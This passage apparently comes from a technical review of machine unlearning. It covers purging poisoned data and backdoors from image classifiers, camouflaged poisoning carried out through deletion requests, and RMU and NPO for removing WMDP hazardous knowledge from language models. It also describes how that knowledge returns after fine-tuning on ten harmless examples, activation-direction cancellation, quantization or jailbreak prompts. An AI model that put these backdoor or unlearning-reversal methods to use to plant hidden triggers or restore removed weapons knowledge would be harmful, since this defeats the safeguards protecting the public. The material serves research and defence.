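The Gaussian test is also relevant to privacy. The researchers save the noise they add to each example. Training makes the model slightly more sensitive to changes that resemble this noise, and they check whether that sensitivity remains after unlearning. A model retrained without the noisy examples would react no more to the saved noise than to fresh noise. Most of the methods did well on a standard membership inference test, but none fully passed this one. A company that relies on membership inference to show that it has removed a customer's letters could therefore be wrong.

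Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. They also move the weights in a different direction. For example, if a model has two weights, and clean data affects only the first while the poison has pushed the second from 0 to 3, the second stays at 3 however long the developer trains on clean data.

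The evidence for both explanations comes from linear models, where the researchers could calculate exactly how the weights should change. The separation is probably less complete in a large language model, since clean training did weaken one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues installed. Still, the separation would explain why continuing to train on the retain set repairs some kinds of damage and not others.

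### When the developer has found only some of it

A complete list of the poison is unlikely in practice. A developer might inspect a random tenth of its data, find 50 suspicious images, and infer that about 450 more are in the rest. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, named the task of repairing a model from such a sample. If D_m is all the manipulated data and D_f is the part that the developer has found, the difficulty depends on the fraction found:

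α = |D_f| / |D_m|

When α is below 1, the retain set still contains poison, so a model retrained on it is no longer a good reference standard. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point. SISA training also has this weakness, because it retrains a shard's model on data that includes any poison left in the shard.

Goel and colleagues poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by adding a small white patch and changing the label to a single wrong class. Models trained on this data put any image with the patch in that class. Retraining without the identified images didn't help until the developer had found at least 80% of the poisoned ones, because about 100 leftover images were enough to keep the backdoor working.

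One existing method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), did much better. It shrinks weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the retain set. SSD removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 50 of the 500 images, but overall accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points. It failed completely in a second test, in which half the cats and half the dogs had their labels swapped. The backdoor depended heavily on a few weights, which SSD could find, whereas the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many.

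The number of poisoned examples left behind may matter more than the fraction found. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. A developer who found 150 of the 250 and retrained without them would probably get a model without the backdoor. If the attacker had planted 1,000, the developer would have to find about 900. That may be easy when the trigger is a fixed phrase, because the developer can identify it from a few examples and find the rest with a text search. It would be much harder if the trigger were a topic or a style of writing. In both cases, the developer can search for the poisoned documents only if it has kept its training corpus.

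### Redirecting the corruption

Later methods try to get better results from a partial list of the poisoned data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) starts from SSD but alters more and more weights until the model stops giving the wrong answer on the known poison. In the paper's tests, this corrected 93.7% of the poisoned cases, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. The average loss of accuracy fell from 5.68% with SSD to 1.41%.

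Potion relies on the corruption being concentrated in a few weights, as it is for a backdoor. Random labelling errors have nothing in common, so the model stores them all over the network. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, designed a method for both kinds of corruption. It works in four steps:

1. Add spare neurons to the trained network.
2. Unlearn the known corrupted examples from the original network without using the retain set, which may contain more of them. This damages the network's general accuracy.
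3. Train the enlarged network on all the data to restore the accuracy. All the known corrupted examples pass through the same group of spare neurons, while each of the other examples passes through its own random selection. The shared group becomes the easiest place for the network to store the corruption, including corruption the developer hasn't found.
4. Remove the spare neurons.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in three ways: with random wrong labels, with labels swapped between two classes, and with a backdoor trigger. For each, they varied the share of corrupted images the developer had found, from 10% to 100%. The table gives averages over all these tests. The combined score is the product of the two accuracies, calculated for each test and then averaged.

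| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Accuracy on clean test images (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 | 36.2 |
| Retraining without the known corrupted images | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 |

Potion scored low mainly on the tests with less regular corruption, which Schoepf and Foster did not design it to handle. REM also did well with a second type of image network and a dataset of house numbers.

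These results show that an unlearning method can beat retraining when the developer has an incomplete list of the poisoned examples. They are limited evidence about repairing a poisoned language model, though, because an image classifier has one correct label for each picture, and success means restoring that label. A chatbot has many acceptable replies, and its developer may not know what the backdoor makes it do. REM also needs the full training set, so the developer must have kept it.

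### Deletion requests that cause harm

So far the developer has chosen what to remove. When users can demand deletion, an attacker can choose too.

In camouflaged poisoning, the attacker contributes two groups of records. The first would install a backdoor on its own, but the second cancels its effect, so the model behaves normally when the company tests it. The attacker later asks the company to delete the second group, and once the company complies, the backdoor starts to work. *ReVeil* (2025) describes a version in which the attacker can prepare the data without access to the company's model. The attacker only needs to contribute records and request their deletion, as any user can.

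Better unlearning makes this attack more reliable, because the retrained model that unlearning is meant to match was trained on the poison without its camouflage, which is what the attacker wants. SISA training would produce such a model with little computation and guarantee that no trace of the camouflage remained.

EN 304 223 recommends that developers repeat their security tests after a major update, but a company may not consider deleting a few records a major update. The tests would probably miss the backdoor anyway, since the company doesn't know the trigger. A more useful precaution is to examine the other records from anyone who asks for a partial deletion, or to offer to delete everything they contributed. An attacker could get around this by using several accounts. The company would also have to keep a record of who contributed what, which is sensitive data.

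Other attacks aim to make the model useless after deletion, according to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024). Approximate methods are an obvious target because they can damage a model even when the deletion request is legitimate, as gradient ascent did in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. Screening the training data may not help. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) studies an attack that uses informative, harmless-looking records. In tests on CIFAR-10, these records evaded every passive detector (a tool that scans the data for signs of poisoning).

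A company can limit the damage by testing each unlearned model on data it has set aside and keeping the old version in service if accuracy drops sharply. But this only postpones the problem if the law requires the deletion. The company would then have to retrain, perhaps at great expense, which may be what the attacker intended. *Hard to Forget*, by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, describes an attack on certified removal that aims directly for this outcome. The attacker crafts records whose removal adds an unusually large error, so the company reaches the limit for retraining sooner and loses much of the time that certified removal was supposed to save.

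### Comparing the model before and after

Deletion can also reveal what someone wanted to hide. If a model is very confident about a customer's letter on Monday and much less confident on Tuesday, an observer who tries the letter on both days can infer that the company trained on it and then removed it. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which attackers used such differences to identify deleted records and sometimes infer their labels and features.

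Zheng and colleagues consider these attacks unrealistic in many cases, because a company usually replaces the old model with the new one. This argument is reasonable for a model on the company's own servers, although a user may have saved the old model's answers. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone who downloaded the old version can keep it.

Their own attacks need only the new model. They assume the company has removed a whole class, which in a face recognition system could mean one person. With access to the weights, an attacker can train small comparison models and look for the class whose influence is missing. With only the model's predicted probabilities, the attacker can construct a typical input for each class and look for the one the model handles differently. These attacks could effectively identify the missing class for five unlearning methods, but only on small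 image datasets, such as those of handwritten digits and clothing.

### When one person's deletion exposes another

A published sum shows why even perfect retraining leaks information. Suppose a firm publishes the total of five employees' bonuses:

2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000 + 7,000 = 21,000

Alice, who received 5,000, asks the firm to delete her record. The firm recalculates the total from the other four, as the formal standard for unlearning requires, and publishes 16,000. Anyone who saw both totals can subtract one from the other and learn Alice's bonus.

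Alice might accept this risk, since she chose to delete her record. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about people who made no such choice. If the firm publishes the median bonus, the first figure is 4,000. After Alice's record is deleted, there are two middle values, 3,000 and 4,000. If the firm publishes the lower one, it reveals the bonus of a colleague who didn't request a deletion. Publishing their average, 3,500, doesn't help, because anyone who remembers the first median can work out the other value.

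A critic could object that the fault lies in publishing an exact median, since it always reveals somebody's value. Cohen and colleagues therefore constructed a task that a system can perform once with differential privacy, by adding enough noise to hide each person's record. In this task, the number of dummy records in the dataset determines which questions about the real records the system must answer. An attacker who owns the dummy records deletes them in stages, and the system must answer a new set of questions each time. Each set of answers reveals little, but together they let the attacker reconstruct almost the entire dataset.

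The number of records the attacker must control can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows, but only if the single release uses an unusually weak form of differential privacy. With the standard form, the attacker needs more records, in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε², where smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

The result shows that a method can satisfy the retraining standard and still expose nearly everyone. It doesn't show that a chatbot would leak its corpus in the same way, because nobody would build a system for this task except to prove the theorem. Cohen and colleagues also give a more natural example, in which a program divides numbers into two clusters, publishes the average of each, and recalculates after every deletion. In simulations, an attacker who deleted their own numbers and watched the averages change could identify some of other people's numbers.

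### Protecting the people who stay

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition of safe deletion that compares what an attacker sees with what the attacker could have worked out anyway. Let M(D) be the first published result, and M(D, y₁) the result after the deletion of record y₁. A system is "undeleted-safe" for up to k deletions if some procedure S can imitate the whole series of results from the first one and the deleted records alone:

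S(M(D), y₁, …, y_k) ≈ (M(D), M(D, y₁), …, M(D, y₁, …, y_k))

The sum passes this test. Anyone who knows the first total, 21,000, and Alice's bonus, 5,000, can calculate the second total without seeing it, so it reveals nothing new about her colleagues. The median fails, because nobody could deduce the second median, 3,000, from the first median, 4,000, and Alice's bonus. Stricter versions of the definition cover attackers who choose which records to take over and delete after seeing each new result.

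The definition doesn't protect Alice or cover anything that the first result already reveals, so a language model that recited a colleague's phone number before any deletion could still pass. Cohen and colleagues chose these limits because stronger definitions rule out ordinary services. One such definition requires that nothing other people see depends on a record that its owner later deletes, which would prohibit a noticeboard where users can post messages and take them down.

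For a published sum, the firm could choose among several defences.

| Defence | Protects Alice? | Protects her colleagues? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add noise to the first total, then subtract each deleted bonus exactly | No | Yes | The error from the first release, which doesn't grow |
| Use differential privacy across the whole series of totals | Yes | Yes | An error that grows at least with the logarithm of the number of deletions |
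| Publish one noisy total and ignore all requests | Yes | Yes | The total becomes out of date, and the firm doesn't honour the requests |

With the first defence, the firm might publish 21,300 and then 16,300. The noise hides the exact total, but the difference is still 5,000.

The same approach suits Cao and Yang's method, which reduces the training data to a few sums. A company can add noise to those sums once and then subtract deleted records from them. This doesn't work for a large neural network. The company could train one with differential privacy from the start, but when Noor and colleagues tried this, one model's accuracy fell sharply.

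A less demanding measure is to process deletions in batches. If Alice and nine others leave at the same time, the change in the total reveals only the sum of their ten bonuses. But the firm has to make Alice wait until there are enough requests, and the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay. Batching also fails if an attacker submitted the other nine requests, because the attacker can subtract those nine bonuses from the sum.

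## RMU: removing hazardous knowledge from a model's weights

Researchers cannot list every training example that contributed to a model's hazardous knowledge, as they could for a customer's records, so they have no model retrained without those examples to compare against. Instead, they test what the model knows before and after unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind and an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

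### What WMDP measures

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and technical consultants wrote its four-choice questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop.

| Field | Questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | The history of biological weapons, virology, genetic work on viruses, and research that makes pathogens more transmissible or virulent |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Gathering information about a target, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and keeping access afterwards |
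| Chemistry | 408 | Obtaining, making, purifying, transporting and using chemical weapons and explosives |

The test is a proxy. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so its questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous information, resembles it or forms part of it. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that experts considered too sensitive and kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute, at least for that model and method.

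Guessing gives a score of about 25% on the test. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs. That inference is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but much less certain for one trained to fail the test.

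### How RMU works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. RMU trains a few layers so that their activations become useless to later layers when the text is about a hazardous subject, and stay the same when it isn't.

The forget set contains the biology papers that the experts used to write their questions, and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set consists of Wikipedia articles. RMU doesn't train on the WMDP questions, because the aim is to remove a whole field of knowledge using only a limited sample of it. Li and colleagues didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

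RMU minimises a loss with two parts:

forget loss = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over tokens of hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over tokens of ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h_new is the activations of the model being trained, and h_old is those of a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is a random unit vector that RMU picks once and keeps fixed. c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets.

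Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, with values (1, 2) for a word in a paper about a virus. If u is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 6.5, the target is (5.2, 3.9), and the forget loss for that word is 4.2² + 1.9² = 21.25. Training moves the activations for all hazardous text towards this same target, regardless of its content. The target is also unusually large, which makes the activations hard for later layers to process. If the training also shifts one activation for an ordinary word by 0.1, the retain loss for that word is 0.01. With α at 1,200, the value used for Zephyr-7B, this adds 12 to the total loss, so training heavily penalises even small changes to the activations for ordinary text.

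RMU measures the activations at one layer (layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and layer 15 in the larger Yi-34B) and changes weights only in that layer and the two before it. All other layers keep their original weights and whatever they had stored about viruses or hacking. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that RMU may hide knowledge more than it removes it.

### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues checked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU.

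| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

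RMU brought scores on the hazardous-knowledge questions close to chance and lowered overall MMLU scores by at most two points. Selective synaptic dampening, which had removed a backdoor from an image classifier in tests by Goel and colleagues, did much worse. It left Zephyr-7B with a score of 50.2% on WMDP biology and reduced its MMLU score to 40.7%.

The overall MMLU score barely reflects the damage RMU does to neighbouring subjects. Two of the three models scored no better than chance on introductory virology, and Yi-34B lost 38 points on computer security. If each subject counts equally, a 26.5-point loss in virology lowers the average across 57 subjects by less than half a point. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that RMU had done almost no harm, and would miss that the model had become useless to a nursing student with questions about viruses.

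Li and colleagues collected ordinary biology papers as a retain set, which might have preserved the model's knowledge of virology. But RMU worked better with the Wikipedia articles, because a retain set too similar to the forget set taught the model the unwanted knowledge again. Li and colleagues suggest access gating, in which approved users, such as virologists, get the original model and everyone else gets the unlearned one. This implies that RMU can't separate dangerous virology from useful virology.

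### Gradient ascent and NPO

RMU works on a model's internal activations. The older approach, gradient ascent, works on its predictions. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, ordinary training reduces the error −log p. Gradient ascent increases that error on the forget set, which is the same as minimising:

L_GA = average of log p over the forget set

Log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, has no lower limit. When p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, log p falls from −4.6 to −9.2. Each training step also pushes on the token's score, the number the model converts into a probability, and this push is proportional to 1 − p. In ordinary training, p rises towards 1 and the push fades as the model learns, but in gradient ascent, p falls towards 0 and the push stays near its maximum even after the model can no longer predict the text. Training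 therefore keeps changing weights that the model needs for everything else it does.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. Its forgetting score improved briefly, then also worsened, because they compared the model with one retrained without the data, which wouldn't write gibberish about a subject it had never studied.

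Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), adapts a training method called DPO, which teaches a model to prefer one reply to another. NPO keeps only the replies to avoid. If r is the probability of a forget-set reply under the current model divided by its probability under the original model, NPO minimises:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

NPO multiplies each gradient ascent step by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the reply's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. At the start, both r and the multiplier are 1. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once the reply is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. Training therefore almost stops on replies the model has already forgotten. As β approaches zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO approaches ordinary gradient ascent.

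Zhang and colleagues showed theoretically that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns the biographies of 200 fictional authors and then has to forget some of them. Earlier methods struggled to forget 10% of the data, but NPO gave reasonable results when forgetting 50%.

NPO removes hazardous knowledge less precisely than RMU. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applied NPO to Zephyr-7B with an added loss to protect the retain set. The model's score on WMDP biology fell from 64.4% to 29.5%, about the same as with RMU, but its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU only lowered it to 57.1%.

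*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) identifies statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set as one reason for poor results, and slower training doesn't remove it. Suppose a retrained reference would still answer 60% of the forgotten questions from what it learned in the retain set. Ascent can push the score down to 20% only by damaging knowledge that the retain set supports. The paper shows that in logistic regression, combining ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set can produce a model further from the retrained reference than the original was. This outcome is a failure when the goal is to remove someone's personal records. A developer removing hazardous knowledge may want the lower score anyway, even though it comes with damage to related subjects.

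### Looking for what remains

Li and colleagues tested whether RMU had left hazardous knowledge behind. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the correct answers from the model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The search jailbroke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500. The jailbreak evidence is limited because they tried only one question from each of the two fields.

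Fine-tuning, however, reversed the unlearning. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr-7B is based, then trained it further on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP score recovered. They argue that a company hosting a model can avoid this by applying RMU after a customer's fine-tuning and before deploying the model. This would not protect open-weight models, which users can fine-tune themselves, and it would again damage the knowledge of virology in every fine-tuned copy.

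The recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge had stayed in the weights, because the forget set could have taught it to the model again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish these explanations. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all of the facts, fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Since the facts it was fine-tuned on can't teach it the others, any improvement on the rest must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

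The test used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its original training: dates of events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set) and training on wrong answers. The measure was the unlearned model's accuracy on the remaining facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. This ratio was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

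This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a ratio of 88% means that the unlearned one scored 70.4%. A model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which is already a ratio of 31%. Subtracting those 25 points from both scores gives a ratio of about 83%, so most of the knowledge had still survived.

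More aggressive unlearning didn't remove the knowledge. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until it ruined the model, cutting accuracy on the retain set to 25%, but fine-tuning still recovered most of the dates.

They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. The first half still held the birthdays, but accuracy on the forgotten ones fell from 98% to 35%. Fine-tuning on some of those birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

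The methods did better on random birthdays taught by fine-tuning the whole model. The ratio stayed below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it was high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result suggests caution about benchmarks like TOFU, where the model also learns the target facts by fine-tuning. A method that does well on TOFU's invented authors could still leave hazardous knowledge from the original training in place.

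Their test can't prove that knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also doesn't cover general skills such as programming, which can't be divided into independent facts.

### Ten harmless examples

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned protected versions of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the WMDP retain set, which excludes the hazardous topics and contains almost no information about the hazardous questions. For comparison, they included a model trained with DPO to refuse hazardous questions, which is ordinary safety training. In a separate test, they left the weights unchanged and removed from each layer's activations a direction they had found by comparing the original and protected models.

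The original model's score on WMDP biology was 64.4%. The table shows what each protected model scored.

| Condition | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| With one direction per layer cancelled | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, and lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. The recovery was 66% for NPO and 80% for refusal training. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered completely. Ten passages of harmless text can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions about hazardous biology, so that knowledge must still have been in the model's weights.

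RMU was the easiest of the three to undo, probably because of its design. RMU pushes the activations for all hazardous text in one direction, but the later layers that use those activations keep their original weights. Cancelling the push gives those layers usable activations again. This explanation fits the title of an analysis of the same RMU model, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. NPO changes the weights more widely, which may be why it was harder to undo, but it also damaged general knowledge more.

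These results also show why one failed attack is weak evidence of removal: a different attack may succeed. Linear probes had found almost nothing in models treated with RMU, but a forum post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, reports that cancelling a direction raised an RMU model's WMDP biology score. In the same post, this method recovered 64% of the loss from NPO. It produced no confirmed recovery from gradient difference, though Deeb and Roger had recovered knowledge after gradient difference by fine-tuning.

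Both kinds of attack by Łucki and colleagues require more than prompting. A provider can prevent both by hosting the model and not letting customers fine-tune it, though prompts alone may also recover some knowledge. A provider that sells fine-tuning is exposed to the first attack, and screening customers' data for dangerous content wouldn't stop it because the ten examples look harmless. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can carry out both attacks. Better scores on a multiple-choice test after an attack contradict the claim that the model no longer has the knowledge, though they don't show that it would give an attacker useful help.

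### Compression to four bits

Some knowledge can return without an attacker. Many people quantize open-weight models before running them, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. With four bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its group, so the software rounds it to the nearest one.

Suppose the two nearest permitted values are 0.10 and 0.11, and unlearning changes a weight from 0.1020 to 0.1018. Both round to 0.10, so compression erases the change. If this happens to most of the weights, the compressed model is nearly the same as a compressed copy of the original and still contains the knowledge the developer tried to remove. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) demonstrated the effect with several kinds of quantization. In one example, compression brought the model's retention of the forgotten knowledge back to about 89%.

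Compression seems to have a smaller effect on WMDP scores. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested six methods on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the average change to a weight was between 47 and 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between the values the compressed format allows. After compression to four bits, methods based on gradient ascent regained roughly 5 to 7 percentage points on the biology questions. Fine-tuning looks like the more serious threat, since training on ten examples of harmless text restored more than 30 points to the RMU version of Zephyr-7B.

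NPO and similar methods survived compression in these experiments mainly because they had little effect to begin with. At standard settings, they lowered forget-set scores by an average of 1.6 points. Stronger settings lowered WMDP biology scores to between 23% and 25%, but also lowered MMLU scores to between 20% and 29.5%. Łucki and colleagues had much better results with NPO on Zephyr-7B, so the outcome depends heavily on the model, the training data and the settings.

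RMU retrains parts of three layers, though Sadhu and colleagues wrongly describe it as making no changes to the weights. Because its changes are concentrated in those layers, they may be large enough to survive rounding. Sadhu and colleagues didn't test RMU, so their experiments can't show whether this happens.

### Attempts to make removal last

Most new methods are still compared on benchmark scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B, with slightly higher MMLU scores, so it does slightly less damage to general knowledge. But RMU also scored well, and its scores did not show that ten examples would reverse most of its effect.

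Tamper-resistant training aims to make later fine-tuning on harmful material fail. One method, RepNoise, trains the model to replace its internal representations of harmful text with noise. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model supplied by RepNoise's developers, trying many more learning rates and training lengths than they had needed for other methods. They eventually matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model. A second method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), is vulnerable to fine-tuning that changes only a small number of added weights, as its developers showed.

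RepNoise made the attacker's work harder, which could stop someone with little skill or money. But the defender can't change the weights after releasing them, while an attacker can try different fine-tuning settings for as long as they like. Only one attacker needs to succeed, because that person can publish the repaired model for everyone else. A developer who reports that a model resisted fine-tuning should therefore say how many settings the testers tried and how much computing they used.

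*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) makes slow relearning the goal of unlearning. Tran and Woo retrain the unlearned model on the forget set and, at each step, record how far its error is above the lowest error that training can reach. The sum of these differences is the relearning convergence delay. For example, differences of 80, 50, 20 and 0 percentage points give a delay of 150. A model that relearns faster, with differences of 80, 10, 0 and 0, has a delay of 90.

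Tran and Woo's method combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. At every step, it also shrinks all the weights slightly and adds random noise, so that small traces of the forget set disappear. They report longer delays than with earlier methods, but their experiments involve classifying and generating images, not removing hazardous biology from a language model. Their theoretical guarantees also assume a simpler training error than a neural network has.

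The measure is also imperfect evidence of removal, because a model gets a longer delay if it starts with a higher error or if something obstructs its training, even when the old knowledge is still there. Deeb and Roger make a similar objection to earlier measures of relearning time, which can give a method a better score for slowing down fine-tuning. Their own test avoids part of this problem by measuring whether the model recovers facts that the attacker never supplied.

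Sadhu and colleagues designed their method, MANSU, to survive compression. It traces which parts of the network contribute most to answers about the forget set and selects ten blocks. It then trains only those blocks to forget, without changing the weights that matter most to the retain set. Finally, if a weight has changed by less than the narrowest gap between permitted values, MANSU enlarges the change to the size of that gap. MANSU changes about 3.2% of the model's weights.

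With Llama 3.1 8B, compression lowered the WMDP biology score by a further 4 points instead of raising it. The MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original, but the paper's own definition of success allows only 2. Sadhu and colleagues report similar results on Qwen-3-8B and on MUSE, a test of memorised text.

They also claim that the enlarged changes are guaranteed to survive rounding, but their rule doesn't fully support this. The permitted values in NF4, the four-bit format they use, are unevenly spaced, so a change as large as the narrowest gap may not move a weight to a new value where the gaps are wider. The measured result doesn't depend on this guarantee, but a developer who uses another format should test the compressed model again.

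Hazardous knowledge that stays removed after compression may still return after fine-tuning. Compression rounds each weight to a nearby value without targeting that knowledge, whereas an attacker can choose training examples that restore it. Before releasing an open-weight model as free of hazardous knowledge, a developer should have outside testers check whether the knowledge returns after compression, after fine-tuning on harmless text, and after fine-tuning on part of the forget set, with the rest held out for testing. The developer should report the virology and computer security scores with the results, since a model can also pass all of these tests by losing the whole subject.

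## The Microsoft and UMass test of six unlearning methods

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts alone, without fine-tuning or changes to a model's activations, could bring back facts after unlearning. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, released the preprint in August, and Microsoft Research publicised it on 30 November in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). Several methods scored above 0.91 on the standard measure of forgetting, but an automated judge found leaked facts in 72.8% to 84.3% of replies to adversarial prompts, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

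### Two hundred invented authors

The experiment uses TOFU, for which GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. One of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was born in Kuwait City to a florist and a game developer. The original training data of a model released before TOFU can't have included these people. Researchers can therefore make a retrained reference with little compute by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on only the authors they want to keep.

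Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about three billion parameters, on all 4,000 pairs. They then tried to make it forget two, ten or twenty authors, or 40, 200 or 400 questions respectively.

Four of the six methods (NPO, RMU, SimNPO and AltPO) change the model's weights. SimNPO simplifies NPO by dropping the comparison with the original model. AltPO also rewards a plausible alternative answer, so that the model doesn't produce gibberish.

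The other two methods are prompt-based and don't change the weights. In-context unlearning (ICUL) fills the prompt with some retained questions and their correct answers, plus the forgotten question with a wrong answer, and then asks the forgotten question again. Soft prompting for unlearning (SPUL) trains a few soft tokens to steer the model away from the forgotten answers. Soft tokens are lists of numbers that go into the model's input in place of words. Both methods only suppress the forgotten answers, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the added input. ICUL also requires the operator to keep a record of what the model is supposed to forget.

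### What the scores measure

Forget Quality starts from a truth ratio for each question in the forget set:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a paraphrased correct answer

If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and the wrong ones 0.02 on average, the ratio is 0.2. A model that never learned the fact should have a ratio closer to 1.

Researchers calculate these ratios for the unlearned model and the retrained reference, then find the largest gap between the two distributions. For example, if 60% of one model's ratios are below 0.5 and 45% of the other's are, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points. This comparison is called a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Forget Quality is its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues treat any value above 0.05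 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

Model Utility measures how well the model retains what it should keep. The model answers three sets of questions, about retained authors, real authors and world facts. Each set is scored on the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the reply and that answer, and a truth ratio. Model Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, so a single low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.6 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.54 but a harmonic mean of 0.27.

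| Method | Forget Quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Model Utility, 2 authors | Successful attacks, 2 authors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.500 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.497 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.484 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 0.495 | 84.3 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.445 | Not attacked |
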